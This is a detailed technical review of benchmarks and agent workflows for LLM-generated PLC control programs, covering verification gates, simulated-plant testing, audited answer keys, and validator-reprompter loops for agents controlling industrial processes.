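Tu and colleagues trace one task from a coking refinery in detail. A flow controller passes a setpoint, or target value, to another part of the plant. The setpoint must be 500 if the measured flow is below 50 kg/h and 2500 if the flow transmitter has a fault. The fault has to take priority because a faulty transmitter's reading cannot show whether the flow is low.

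Two of the earlier systems never got as far as a running program. LLM4PLC's program had a syntax error in its variable declarations, and AutoPLC's used an alarm variable that did not exist. Agents4PLC's program compiled. In simplified form, it does this:

```
IF Fault THEN
    Setpoint := 2500.0;
END_IF;

IF Flow < 50.0 THEN
    Setpoint := 500.0;
END_IF;
```

If the transmitter fails and its reading drops to zero, both conditions are true. The second block then overwrites 2500 with 500, much as the start block overrode the guard door in the swapped conveyor program.

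SemaPLC's first version that compiled had a different fault. It switched the controller to manual in both situations, with a fixed manual value of 2500. In the live run, the agent forced the flow to 30 kg/h and expected 500, but the program returned 2500. The model then made the manual value depend on the cause:

```
IF Fault THEN
    ManualValue := 2500.0;
ELSE
    ManualValue := 500.0;
END_IF;
```

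The edit invalidated both the earlier compilation pass and the failed verdict, so the new version had to go through all the checks again. The table shows the setpoints that follow from the published code.

| Situation | Required | Agents4PLC | SemaPLC, before repair | SemaPLC, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow, no fault | 500 | 500 | **2500** | 500 |
| Fault, reading of 50 or more | 2500 | 2500 | 2500 | 2500 |
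| Fault, reading below 50 | 2500 | **500** | 2500 | 2500 |

The faults a live run can find depend on the scenarios tested. Forcing the flow to 30 kg/h exposed SemaPLC's fault immediately, but Agents4PLC's program gives the right answer in that test. Its fault appears only when the transmitter has failed and the reading is also low. Tu and colleagues inferred this from the code without running it.

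### Results with seven models

Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC on the 117 isolated tasks with the same seven models used for the three earlier systems. Under the 80% rule, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of the tasks on average. Agents4PLC, the best of the earlier systems, passed 63.9%, and SemaPLC's own agent passed 55.3% without its PLC tools and guidance.

The other evaluation has 65 tasks inside existing projects, based on ten industrial plants in the Spec2Control collection. Each task is to write the control logic for one plant section. The program has to use the project's function blocks and compile with the rest of the project.

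To score a program, the researchers load it and a hidden reference program onto a live runtime and run both through up to six scenarios. One scenario tests normal operation, others push an analogue input past a configured limit, and the last inverts the Boolean inputs. The score is the average share of outputs whose sampled values match the reference, and a program that does not compile scores zero. SemaPLC averaged 52.2, compared with 31.4 for AutoPLC, the best of the earlier systems tested.

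| Model | Isolated tasks passed, SemaPLC | Project score, LLM4PLC | Project score, Agents4PLC | Project score, AutoPLC | Project score, SemaPLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 69.2% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 31.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.2% | 26.1 | 30.8 | 43.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75.2% | 6.6 | 11.4 | 19.8 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.5% | 18.4 | 28.3 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.2% | 13.9 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 57.4 |
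| GLM-5.2 | 76.1% | 34.6 | 44.6 | 21.9 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.1% | 54.5 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| Mean | 72.6% | 22.4 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 52.2 |

SemaPLC came first with every model, but its lead almost disappeared with the strongest, GPT-5.5. With that model, it passed 96 of the isolated tasks to AutoPLC's 93 and led Agents4PLC by 1.8 points on the project tasks. Differences this small could be chance, and the acceptance loop may help even less with stronger models.

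With a project score of 52.2, the share of completely correct programs could be much lower than 52%, because a program with half its outputs wrong still earns about 50 points. The scoring also leaves out any output whose name suggests an alarm or a fault, although operators depend on those outputs when something goes wrong.

Tu and colleagues also report a "static" score, on which SemaPLC averaged 81.6 and the earlier systems between 71.7 and 75.7. They conclude that running the code separates the methods much more clearly than static scoring does. That is true of this score, which comes from searching the program text for required calls, constants and other fragments. Agents4PLC's refinery program would satisfy a search for 500 and 2500 because it contains both numbers. The comparison provides little evidence about model checking, which was not part of the project evaluation.

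### What each check adds and what it costs

Tu and colleagues repeated the project tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding one check at a time. They also classified 3,590 comparisons, each covering one output in one scenario. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of these comparisons with each kind of failure, and the last two columns give averages per task.

| Checks in the loop | Project score | Program not built or run | Output missing | Wrong value | Tokens | Model requests |
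|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 33.4% | 41.3% | 2.1% | 34,000 | 8.9 |
| Specification review | 30.3 | 24.5% | 35.7% | 9.5% | 60,000 | 14.6 |
| Review and compilation | 43.7 | 19.7% | 20.0% | 16.6% | 74,000 | 25.5 |
| Review, compilation and live run | 54.1 | 3.3% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 129,000 | 47.8 |

Compilation gives the largest improvement, 13.4 points, mainly because a program that does not build scores zero. It also uses the fewest tokens per point gained, about 1,000, compared with about 3,600 for the specification review and about 5,300 for the live run.

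Wrong values become more common as checks are added. Tu and colleagues explain that a program has to run before anyone can observe a wrong value, which must account for much of the increase. Even so, with all three checks in place, 31% of values are wrong when the output exists. Of the 24.4% in the table, 17.3 points come from scenarios with a breached limit and 7.1 from normal operation. A task has only one normal scenario but can have several breaches, so this difference alone does not show that the programs handle breaches less reliably, though Tu and colleagues see it as evidence that breaches are the hardest case.

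A missing output means that the program lacks one of the function-block outputs in the reference. Missing outputs account for 18.2% of the comparisons even with every check in place. Some of these programs may have used different blocks, but others probably lack the logic for a device.

One likely reason that so many errors survive the live run is that SemaPLC's agent tests with its own scenarios. It has no access to the scoring scenarios, so it can repair only the faults that its own inputs expose. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap of this kind when coding agents built other agents from written requirements. Builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available during development averaged 9.9 on hidden cases.

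The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule. Each version of the loop adds a check, but no version keeps all the checks while letting the model stop when it likes or rely on verdicts from before an edit. The results are good evidence that the checks help, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from matching verdicts to logs or from cancelling verdicts after edits.

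On isolated tasks, SemaPLC took 71 seconds per task, compared with 454 for Agents4PLC, and both made about six requests to the model. On project tasks, both systems took just under six minutes, but SemaPLC made 34.1 requests per task and Agents4PLC made 6.9. Some of SemaPLC's advantage on project tasks may come from having more attempts.

### Faulty answer keys and missing verdicts

Before the evaluation on isolated tasks, PLC engineers audited the benchmark's formal properties and found defects in 43 of the 117 tasks. Some properties had a wrong constant or the opposite of the intended value. Others contradicted the design, used a threshold that was not in the requirement, repeated another property or were true of any program.

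The audit had three rounds. Reviewers first flagged possible defects independently. They then rechecked each one from scratch, using complete truth tables for Boolean logic and step-by-step simulation for state machines. A blind third round settled the disagreements. The engineers repaired only the defects that at least two rounds had confirmed. The revised benchmark changes 53 tasks and has 607 properties instead of 629. In seven of the changed tasks, the only change was to complete the description.

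These defects can raise or lower a score. Wrong properties and missing verdicts can both cause a correct program to fail. But if one of a task's five properties is true of any program, such as "the valve is open or closed", a program that satisfies only three of the other four scores 80% and passes. Scores from the original benchmark are therefore not comparable with those from the revised one, and some programs that earlier evaluations marked as failures may have been correct.

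Tu and colleagues tested every system on the same revised tasks, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. The team that built SemaPLC also ran the audit, but it published the revised data, so other researchers can check the changes.

Timers can also prevent a formal checker from reaching a verdict. Tu and colleagues examined the checker's verdicts on 1,293 programs from their SemaPLC runs. Thirty-two used an on-delay timer, and the checker did not reach a verdict on any of their 174 properties, so all 32 programs scored zero whether or not they were correct.

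Timers appear in only about 2.5% of the programs, so this has little direct effect on the average, and a pass rate of 72.6% is almost no evidence about timed logic, which is common in real machines. The rule could also reward poor engineering. A program that counts scans with an ordinary integer might get a verdict where one with a standard timer would not, but its delays would change whenever someone changed the scan time.

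Missing verdicts are also common in programs without timers. Across all 1,293 programs, about 23% of the properties had no verdict. Some of the gap between 72.6% and 100% must therefore reflect the limits of the checker. Tu and colleagues use the timer result to argue for live runs, where timers actually run. A live run can show that a five-second delay works in the scenarios tested, but it cannot prove that the delay is right for every sequence of inputs.

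### Wrong acceptances and missed programs

Tu and colleagues' scores cover every task, whether or not the gate accepted the program. An engineer using SemaPLC would also want to know how often an accepted program is wrong and how often the gate rejects a correct one. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on both. They ran SemaPLC's published agent and gate with GPT-4o on their 301 CycleBench tasks, then compared each final program scan by scan with the hidden reference.

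| | Matched the reference | Did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the gate | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Not accepted | 69 | 157 | 226 |
| Total | 138 | 163 | 301 |

The two error rates follow directly:

false acceptance = 6 / 75 = 8%

missed acceptance = 69 / 138 = 50%

Of all the final programs, 46% were correct, compared with 92% of those the gate accepted. An engineer could therefore trust an accepted program much more than an average one from this system. However, the gate accepted a program on only a quarter of the tasks, leaving out half of the correct programs.

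Of the 69 correct programs that the gate missed, its own checks rejected 42, probably because a check or its expected result was wrong. Another 14 had no complete record of the checks, and the remaining 13 had no current verdict. Withholding acceptance from those last 27 was right on the available evidence, even though the code was correct.

When a gate rejects a correct program, an engineer loses some time reviewing it or running the checks again. A false acceptance can put a faulty program on a machine, so it makes sense for the gate to err towards rejection. An 8% false-acceptance rate might be tolerable if an engineer still tests every program on the plant, but it is far too high for code that would go straight into operation.

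SemaPLC's gate is also not clearly better than the simpler rule of accepting every program that compiles. When GPT-4o answered the same tasks from a direct prompt, 254 programs compiled and 219 of those were correct, so 14% of the programs accepted under that rule would have been wrong. SemaPLC's gate accepted only 75 programs, so its true error rate in this setup could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The two rates also come from different programs, and the tasks on which the gate accepted a program may have been easier than average.

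The experiment gives some support to SemaPLC's limit of two repairs. The number of correct programs rose from 96 without repairs to 138 with one repair per check. A second repair fixed three programs and broke three others, while using 6.8% more tokens.

Chen and colleagues do not present their reconstruction as a full reproduction of SemaPLC. They used an adapter to fit the system to their tasks and stopped each task after 12 model calls, 180,000 tokens, two dollars or 20 minutes. In Tu and colleagues' trial, isolated tasks took 6.5 requests on average, so 12 calls would be enough for many tasks but could cut off the difficult ones. GPT-4o is also older than any of the seven models Tu and colleagues used. It solved 219 tasks from a direct prompt but only 138 inside the reconstruction, which suggests that the adapter, the budget or the model's difficulty with a long series of tool calls left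 it with many fewer correct programs. The 50% rate of missed acceptance may therefore be much higher than SemaPLC would have with a current model and a full budget.

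## Testing generated programs in a simulated plant

A control program only issues commands, and the machine takes time to carry them out. The October 2026 benchmark *PLCWorld* illustrates the problem with a gripper that must hold a workpiece before a lift raises it. A generated program tells the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then starts the lift. The logic could look like this:

```
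Grip := Grip OR Start;
GripTimer(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := GripTimer.Q;
```

One of the benchmark's easy tasks has a 10-millisecond scan and a gripper that takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds to close. In this task, if Start arrives in scan 0, the program above starts the lift in scan 15, however long the gripper takes to close.

| Closing time | Gripper holds the workpiece from | Lift starts | Result |
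|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ms | end of scan 11 | scan 15 | the workpiece rises |
| 180 ms | never (it would finish closing in scan 17) | scan 15 | **the workpiece stays behind** |

The outputs are identical in both rows, and the commands come in the right order. A test with a prepared list of inputs, like those Chen and colleagues used, could hide the failure, because the list might switch a Holding sensor to true in scan 18 even though the workpiece was still on the table.

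The repair is to wait for the sensor:

```
Lift := Grip AND Holding;
```

This version starts the lift in scan 12 with the faster gripper and in scan 18 with the slower one. A model checker would also find the original fault, but only if someone had specified the property that Lift requires Holding. A simulated plant can reveal the fault without that property because the test checks where the workpiece ends up.

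### One scan of the closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the program's outputs change the simulated plant, and the plant's new state determines the next sensor readings. *PLCWorld* describes each scan with three equations:

(Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ; Δt)

Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, Yₜ, θₜ, Δt)

Xₜ₊₁ = H(Pₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

X is the inputs, Y the outputs, C the values the program keeps between scans, and P the state of the plant. Δt is the scan time, and θ represents the external conditions of the test, such as when a start signal arrives. Exec runs the program once, F moves the plant forward by one scan, and H computes the sensor readings.

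In scan 15 with the slower gripper, the inputs X₁₅ include Holding = false, and the stored values C₁₅ include a timer that started 15 scans earlier. Exec runs the program, the timer fires, and the outputs Y₁₅ set both Grip and Lift to true. F then advances the plant by 10 milliseconds. The gripper has now been closing for 160 of its 180 milliseconds, and the lift begins to rise. The simulator treats a workpiece as held only if the gripper finishes closing while the workpiece is in position, so this workpiece stays where it is. H then computes the inputs for scan 16, in which Holding is still false.

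The simulation continues after the program signals that it has finished, because the signal may be false or the result may not last. In the easy gripper task, the program must finish by scan 1,550 and then keep holding the product until scan 1,600.

### Virtual commissioning

Automation engineers tested programs on simulated machines long before language models could write them. In commissioning, engineers get a new machine running and correct its program on site. Virtual commissioning moves some of this work to a simulation before the real machine exists.

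*Virtual commissioning* (2025) is a technical rule from VDI, Germany's association of engineers. An earlier edition, VDI (2016), lists three set-ups. In model-in-the-loop testing, the controller is itself a model. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual control program on an emulated controller, and hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real controller to a simulated plant. The new benchmark is closest to software-in-the-loop, although it runs ST with its own software instead of a vendor's emulator.

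*Simulation-Based Auto-Generated PLC Program Validation for Estabilishing Autonomous Manufacturing* (So, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the carmakers Hyundai and Kia already use virtual commissioning for generated code. Their software converts flowcharts into ladder diagrams by fixed rules, without a language model. An emulated PLC then runs the program and exchanges signals with a 3D model of the production line, which can reveal collisions as well as logic errors. Hyundai applied the method to the body shop of a new electric-vehicle plant. The paper reports large reductions in programming time and errors but gives no figures. It also mentions a version in which a language model would write the program, but gives no results for it.

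The main obstacle to simulated testing is building the plant model. Hoffmann, Schumann and colleagues, in *Virtual commissioning of manufacturing systems a review and new approaches for simplification*, found that the savings from virtual commissioning depend on sufficiently detailed models. Building these takes expertise and considerable effort, which makes the method unattractive to smaller companies. However quickly a language model writes a program, an engineer still needs a model of the machine to test it this way.

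### A hundred tasks and 473 cases

The benchmark's developers, at Dongguk University in Seoul and the company MOAI Technologies, looked for recurring relations between actions in 2,201 industrial files, including PLC programs, electrical drawings and equipment manuals. In one such relation, a tool must retract before another device can move. They then built 100 new tasks around these relations, with their own layouts, signals and numbers. Half the tasks concern device motion and half concern material handling.

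The difficulty level depends on how far the dependencies between actions extend, regardless of the length of the program.

| Level | Tasks | Task-condition pairs | Dependencies | Average number of signals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 106 | within one basic function | 8 | steady a swinging hoist hook and stop its trolley |
| Medium | 40 | 197 | between functions of one job | 19 | put a product into a moving pocket |
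| Hard | 30 | 170 | between independent jobs that share equipment | 93 | assemble, inspect, rework and send out products on one turntable |

Each task runs under several conditions that differ in details such as device response times, starting positions or incoming requests. The model is given the permitted ranges but not the test values. A single program must work under all the conditions for its task, and each run under one condition counts as a case.

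Four practitioners, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed all 100 task descriptions, and the developers revised 18 of them. One description, for example, seemed to require a particular order for returning the axes when other orders were equally safe.

The developers also tested the software that judges the runs. Their reference programs succeeded without a safety violation in all 473 cases, as did 72 programs that solved the tasks differently. They then wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, each breaking a particular requirement, and the rule meant to catch each fault did so under at least one condition. In 16 of the 739 runs of these programs, the fault did not appear under the simulated conditions, just as the faster gripper hides the fixed wait. A single simulated run is therefore a weaker test than a set of runs across the permitted range of conditions.

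### Results by difficulty

Six models each wrote three programs per task from a single prompt, with no tools and no chance to correct errors. A case counted as a success if the plant reached the required state in time, with the necessary events in the right order, and stayed there for the specified time. The table combines the motion and handling tasks.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All cases |
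|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.96% | 84.09% | 24.51% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.5 did equally well on easy and medium tasks, so dependencies within a single job seem to have made little difference. Its success rate fell sharply on the hard tasks, where separate jobs had to share equipment. But the hard tasks also have about five times as many signals as the medium ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

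Tight completion deadlines explain few of the failures. Across all the models and workflows tested, 3,331 runs entered the simulation and then failed or broke a safety rule. In 2,429 of these (73%), the program did not validly complete the task by its deadline. When the developers doubled the time allowed for completion and reran the same programs, only 45 of the 2,429 runs succeeded. Most of the programs must have been stuck or wrong, although deadlines for individual requests within a task stayed the same and could account for some failures.

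### Completed tasks with safety violations

*PLCWorld* judges safety separately. A run has a safety violation if the program breaks any of the task's stated constraints, for example by giving two conflicting commands or moving a device without its interlock. The violation counts even if the plant recovers and completes the task.

A higher success rate can come with more violations. On the hard handling tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 4.4%, but Gemini had violations in slightly more of its simulated runs (54.8% compared with 53.1%). The difference was much larger on the hard motion tasks. In a single set of programs generated from a direct prompt, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 22.9% of cases and had violations in 73.3% of runs. With an adapted version of LLM4PLC, it succeeded in no cases but had violations in only 43.8% of runs. One possible reason is that a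 program that gets stuck early has fewer opportunities to do something dangerous.

Some runs completed the task but also broke a safety rule, so a test that checked only for task completion would have passed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a safety rule in 71 of the 758 runs in which it completed the task, and GPT-5.5 did so in 16 of 889.

### The Execution Gap

The benchmark also measures how often a program passes a preliminary check and then fails in the plant. It calls this share the Execution Gap:

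Execution Gap = accepted cases with a failure or a safety violation / all accepted cases

A case with both problems counts once. For the two models with the highest overall success rates, the calculation is:

GPT-5.5: 520 / 1,393 = 37.33%

Gemini 3.8 Flash: 359 / 1,170 = 30.68%

Gemini's gap is smaller, but its programs also passed the preliminary check less often. Each model had 1,419 cases, so the check accepted 98.17% of GPT-5.5's and 82.45% of Gemini's. The share of all cases that were both accepted and free of faults is the acceptance rate multiplied by one minus the gap:

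GPT-5.5: 98.17% × 62.67% = 61.5%

Gemini 3.8 Flash: 82.45% × 69.32% = 57.2%

| Model | Accepted | Execution Gap | Accepted and free of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 37.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.5% | 30.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 33.2% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.5% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.1% | 46.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 87.7% | 1.9% |

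GPT-5.5 does better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on this measure, though the difference could be due to the choice of tasks. The gap still matters to an engineer who can discard a rejected program and ask for another. But the rejected programs may belong to harder tasks, in which case their replacements would fail more often than the accepted programs did.

The preliminary check only parses the program and confirms that it has the required structure, declares the right inputs and outputs, does not write to any inputs and uses only supported language features. It does not compile the program with an outside compiler or prove anything about it. The name "Execution Gap" could therefore suggest more serious verification than these programs had passed.

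Compiling the programs would probably not narrow the gap much. The adapted version of AutoPLC produced programs that compiled in CODESYS for 94 of the 100 tasks. These programs failed or broke a safety rule in 179 of 452 cases (39.6%), compared with 40.7% for all AutoPLC programs that passed the preliminary check.

### Four workflows with their own checks

The developers also adapted LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC to the benchmark. All four used GPT-5.5 and produced one program per task. The first row of the table shows results for one matching set of programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from a direct prompt. The token counts and times are medians from a separate run on 18 tasks.

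| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All cases | Runs with a violation | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 80.2% | 80.2% | 27.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 12,000 | 99 s |
| LLM4PLC | 81.1% | 80.7% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 19.4% | 48,000 | 321 s |
| Agents4PLC | 78.3% | 74.6% | 11.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% | 73,000 | 453 s |
| AutoPLC | 88.7% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 63.0% | 15.6% | 31,000 | 134 s |
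| SemaPLC | 82.1% | 79.7% | 10.6% | 55.4% | 19.1% | 524,000 | 231 s |

None of the four consistently improved the results. AutoPLC's overall lead of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC may have made the results worse, since both fell clearly below the average of GPT-5.5's three direct attempts. Most of the losses came from the hard tasks. On easy and medium tasks together, LLM4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC all succeeded slightly more often than the direct prompt.

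The adaptations may explain part of this. LLM4PLC ran without its human engineer, and the developers had to reconstruct Agents4PLC from its paper because the published software was incomplete. AutoPLC could retrieve from 66 general cases, none from the benchmark, whereas in its original trial the solved cases came from the same libraries as the test tasks. The choice of model also matters. SemaPLC's advantage had almost disappeared with GPT-5.5 in Tu and colleagues' own trial, and a weaker model might have gained more from the checks.

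The budgets were another limitation, especially for formal verification. The developers gave the model checker 120 seconds per run in LLM4PLC and 120 seconds per candidate program in Agents4PLC. With LLM4PLC, it timed out on 63 of 100 tasks and crashed or otherwise failed on another 23. Only one task ended with a formally accepted plan. With Agents4PLC, 69 tasks ended in a timeout. More time alone would not have helped much, because when the developers later gave LLM4PLC's 63 timed-out models 300 seconds each, 61 timed out again. In 15 of these, the checker found a violated property before it ran out of time. The adapted system did not pass findings from unfinished checks to the language model, which may therefore have missed some useful error reports.

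Even when the model checker finished, its results did not separate good programs from bad ones. Agents4PLC verified the properties of 11 programs, which succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. For another 14 tasks, it ran out of attempts with a property still violated, yet the final programs succeeded in 49 of 53 cases, the same 92% rate. The two groups contain different tasks, so this is not a fair test of model checking, but it suggests that many of the properties were wrong or irrelevant to the outcome, or that some of the violations could not occur in the plant.

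The programs for 89 tasks passed SemaPLC's own checks, but they succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases (58%) and had a safety violation in 81.

A simpler possible explanation for these results is that none of the four workflows tested its programs on a plant. The models never received the simulation results, so the experiment does not show whether the models could have used that feedback to repair the programs.

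### Waiting for a receipt before letting go

All three failures among Agents4PLC's 11 verified programs came from one program. Its code and the properties meant to test it contained the same wrong interpretation of the requirement.

In this task, a gripper starts out holding a workpiece and has to release it onto a receiver. An input called X22 becomes true once the receiver has the workpiece. The model took X22 to mean that the receiver was ready for it. With names in place of addresses, the central logic of the program amounts to this:

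```
IF Started AND Received THEN
    OpenGripper := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The program opens the gripper only after Received becomes true, but Received becomes true only after the gripper opens. The gripper starts closed and Received starts false, so neither can change.

Agents4PLC had derived its properties from the requirement without seeing the code, but it made the same mistake there. One property made Received a condition for opening the gripper. Another required Received to be true whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the task was complete:

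G ((OpenGripper ∧ ¬Done) → Received)

The faulty program satisfies this formula, but a correct program would violate it by opening the gripper before the receipt. If a correct program had reached the model checker, the repair loop would have prompted the language model to make it faulty.

The model checker had no model of the plant, so in its search Received could become true while the gripper was still holding the workpiece. The program could then open the gripper, so the checker did not report that the program was stuck.

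In the simulated plant, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions. It therefore could not drop anything, and the runs had no safety violations. The proof and the safety record alone would not have shown that the program did nothing useful.

The model checker could have proved that this program never opens the gripper if it had been given one more assumption, that Received stays false until the gripper opens. But a language model that had misread X22 would probably have got this assumption wrong as well. The simulation exposed the error because its developers had built the receiver's behaviour separately, with the correct meaning of the signal.

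The developers present this as one way a verified program can fail and do not estimate how common it is. They checked the program, the properties and the recorded runs by hand, which would be a lot of work to repeat for thousands of failures.

### What the simulation leaves out

The tasks are synthetic, and the developers have not compared the simulated plants with measurements from real equipment. The source files are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well the tasks represent industrial work. The simulator models positions, response times and which device holds a workpiece, but not contact forces or deformation, so it cannot show, for example, a heavy part slipping out of a fully closed gripper. The safety verdict covers only the constraints listed for each task, under the conditions tested.

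The developers checked how the simulator executes ST by also running 1,205 of the generated programs through Matiec, and the success and safety verdicts agreed in all 5,570 cases. Both versions used the same plant model, so an error in that model would have affected them equally. The comparison also left out the 979 programs that Matiec rejected. Many of these may have been sound, since Matiec also rejected 31 of the 100 reference programs over details such as how they converted between number types.

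Because of these limits, a failure in the simulation is more informative than a success. For example, a program that waits for a receipt before releasing the workpiece would get stuck on any machine whose sensor works as described. A program that succeeds in the simulation could still fail on a real machine for reasons the simulator does not model.

### Newer models

The scores are likely to go out of date quickly. On this benchmark, the success rate rose from 2% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 63% for the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. Some of this increase came from following the required format more often, since only 15% of GPT-4o's cases passed the preliminary check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which the benchmark does not include.

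In December 2026, the automation company Rockwell and the chipmaker NVIDIA demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code on local hardware. According to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026), the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation.

In the most recent test with plant data, from November 2026, Chang and Khan gave a Claude agent a 24-hour recording from a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, in which a Siemens controller runs a simulated water-treatment process. The agent had to work out the rules by which the controller drives a pump and a valve. It found, for instance, that the pump command depends on two switching thresholds and approaches its target gradually. On 64 hours of new data, its program's commands matched the recorded ones with an R² of 0.995 for the pump and 0.997 for the valve, where 1 is a perfect match.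 The program also helped to detect a 96-second attack on the pump, because the recorded command differed from the calculated one. A simple alarm based on this difference caught the attack with 12 false alarms, compared with 489 for an alarm based on the pump command's normal range. But the program only calculated commands from recorded inputs and never controlled the process, so its errors could not affect the next sensor readings.

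## Validating and reprompting an agent that acts on a running process

An agent that operates a running plant issues commands, such as closing a valve or lowering a setpoint, and the process keeps changing while a validator checks each one. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz at Imperial College London introduced a loop that tests each proposal and sends rejected ones back to the model. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), they applied it to fault recovery and continuous temperature control.

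### The loop step by step

1. A monitor reads the sensors and compares them with the limits for the plant's current operating state. When a reading leaves those limits, the monitor calls the actor.
2. The actor, a language model, receives the current state, the desired state and the plant's constraints, and proposes an action.
3. A digital twin, which is a simulation of this particular plant, applies the action to a copy of the current state and returns the predicted result.
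4. The validator checks the prediction against the plant's rules. It either accepts the action or reports which limits it would break.
5. After a rejection, the reprompter, another language model, turns the report into a new prompt, and the actor tries again.
6. If the loop reaches its iteration limit without an accepted action, a conservative fallback policy, a safety system or a human operator takes over.

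Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the loop as equations. In simplified notation:

a ~ model(x, f, K, h)

z = V(x, a, M)

Here x is the plant's state, f the detected fault, K the relevant knowledge about the plant, and h the reasons for earlier rejections. The model samples an action a, and the validator V tests it using M, which is either a set of permitted transitions or a simulation. The action reaches the plant only if the verdict z is "accept". If the plant has barely changed since the last attempt, h is the only new information in the prompt.

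The errors a validator can find depend on M, the model it uses to check the agent's actions. A symbolic validator checks, for example, that the named valve exists and that the plant can move directly from one state to the next. This takes very little computation, but it would accept a temperature setpoint that the plant cannot reach because its cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation would reveal that problem but takes longer.

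Fixed rules have gradually taken over some of the work done by language models. In the 2024 experiment, the operator, validator and reprompter were all language models, and the validator also did the digital twin's job. In 2025, the twin was ordinary code and the validator applied rule-based checks. Even then, one validator was a language model whose only task was to run a checking tool and repeat its true-or-false answer. Ordinary code could pass on that answer without the risk of miscopying it. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the framework that uses deterministic checks and hands over to a safety fallback after a time limit.

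The fallback matters because a rejected action should never reach the plant. In both 2025 experiments, however, the loop stayed in control when it reached its limit. It kept the last recovery path in one experiment and applied the best available heater setting in the other. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but in a plant it would allow actions the validator had rejected.

### One heater and four models

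The 2024 experiment used a small heater on a laboratory microcontroller board. For 40 minutes, the model had to act like a household thermostat, switching the heater off when the temperature rose above 27 °C and on again when it fell below 25 °C. It received the temperature, the heater's current state and the two limits, and answered 1 for heating or 0 for no heating. The experiment tested four OpenAI models, all of which are now old.

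| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 423 | 349 | 554 | 128 |
| Right at first | 254 | 253 | 552 | 120 |
| Rejected | 169 | 96 | 2 | 8 |
| Corrected after reprompting | 107 | 61 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy before reprompting | 60.04% | 72.49% | 99.63% | 93.75% |
| Accuracy after reprompting | 85.34% | 89.97% | 99.81% | 96.09% |

The GPT-4o mini column in the published table contains errors. It lists 394 actions, 61 rejections and 96 corrections, which would mean more corrections than rejections. The published percentages instead fit 349 actions, 96 rejections and 61 corrections. That leaves 253 actions that were not rejected, and 253 / 349 is 72.49%. Adding the 61 corrections gives (253 + 61) / 349, or 89.97%.

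The improvement for GPT-3.5 follows from the counts:

before = 254 / 423 = 60.0%

share of rejected actions corrected = 107 / 169 = 63.3%

after = (254 + 107) / 423 = 85.3%

The 25-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the task has only two possible answers, and rejecting one reveals that the other is correct. A single line of code that reversed every rejected answer would have corrected all 169, but GPT-3.5 still got 62 of them wrong.

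Other models have the same weakness. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at questions from nine tasks. A separate model that could see the correct answer explained each mistake without revealing that answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others.

### What the validator has to get right

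A simple formula separates the contributions of the model and the validator:

final accuracy = p + (1 − p)dq

Here p is the share of actions that are right at first, d is the share of wrong actions that the validator detects, and q is the share of detected errors that the model then corrects. For GPT-3.5, p is 0.600. Its right and rejected actions add up to 423, so the counts contain no undetected errors. With d = 1 and q = 0.633, the formula gives

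0.600 + 0.400 × 1 × 0.633 = 0.853

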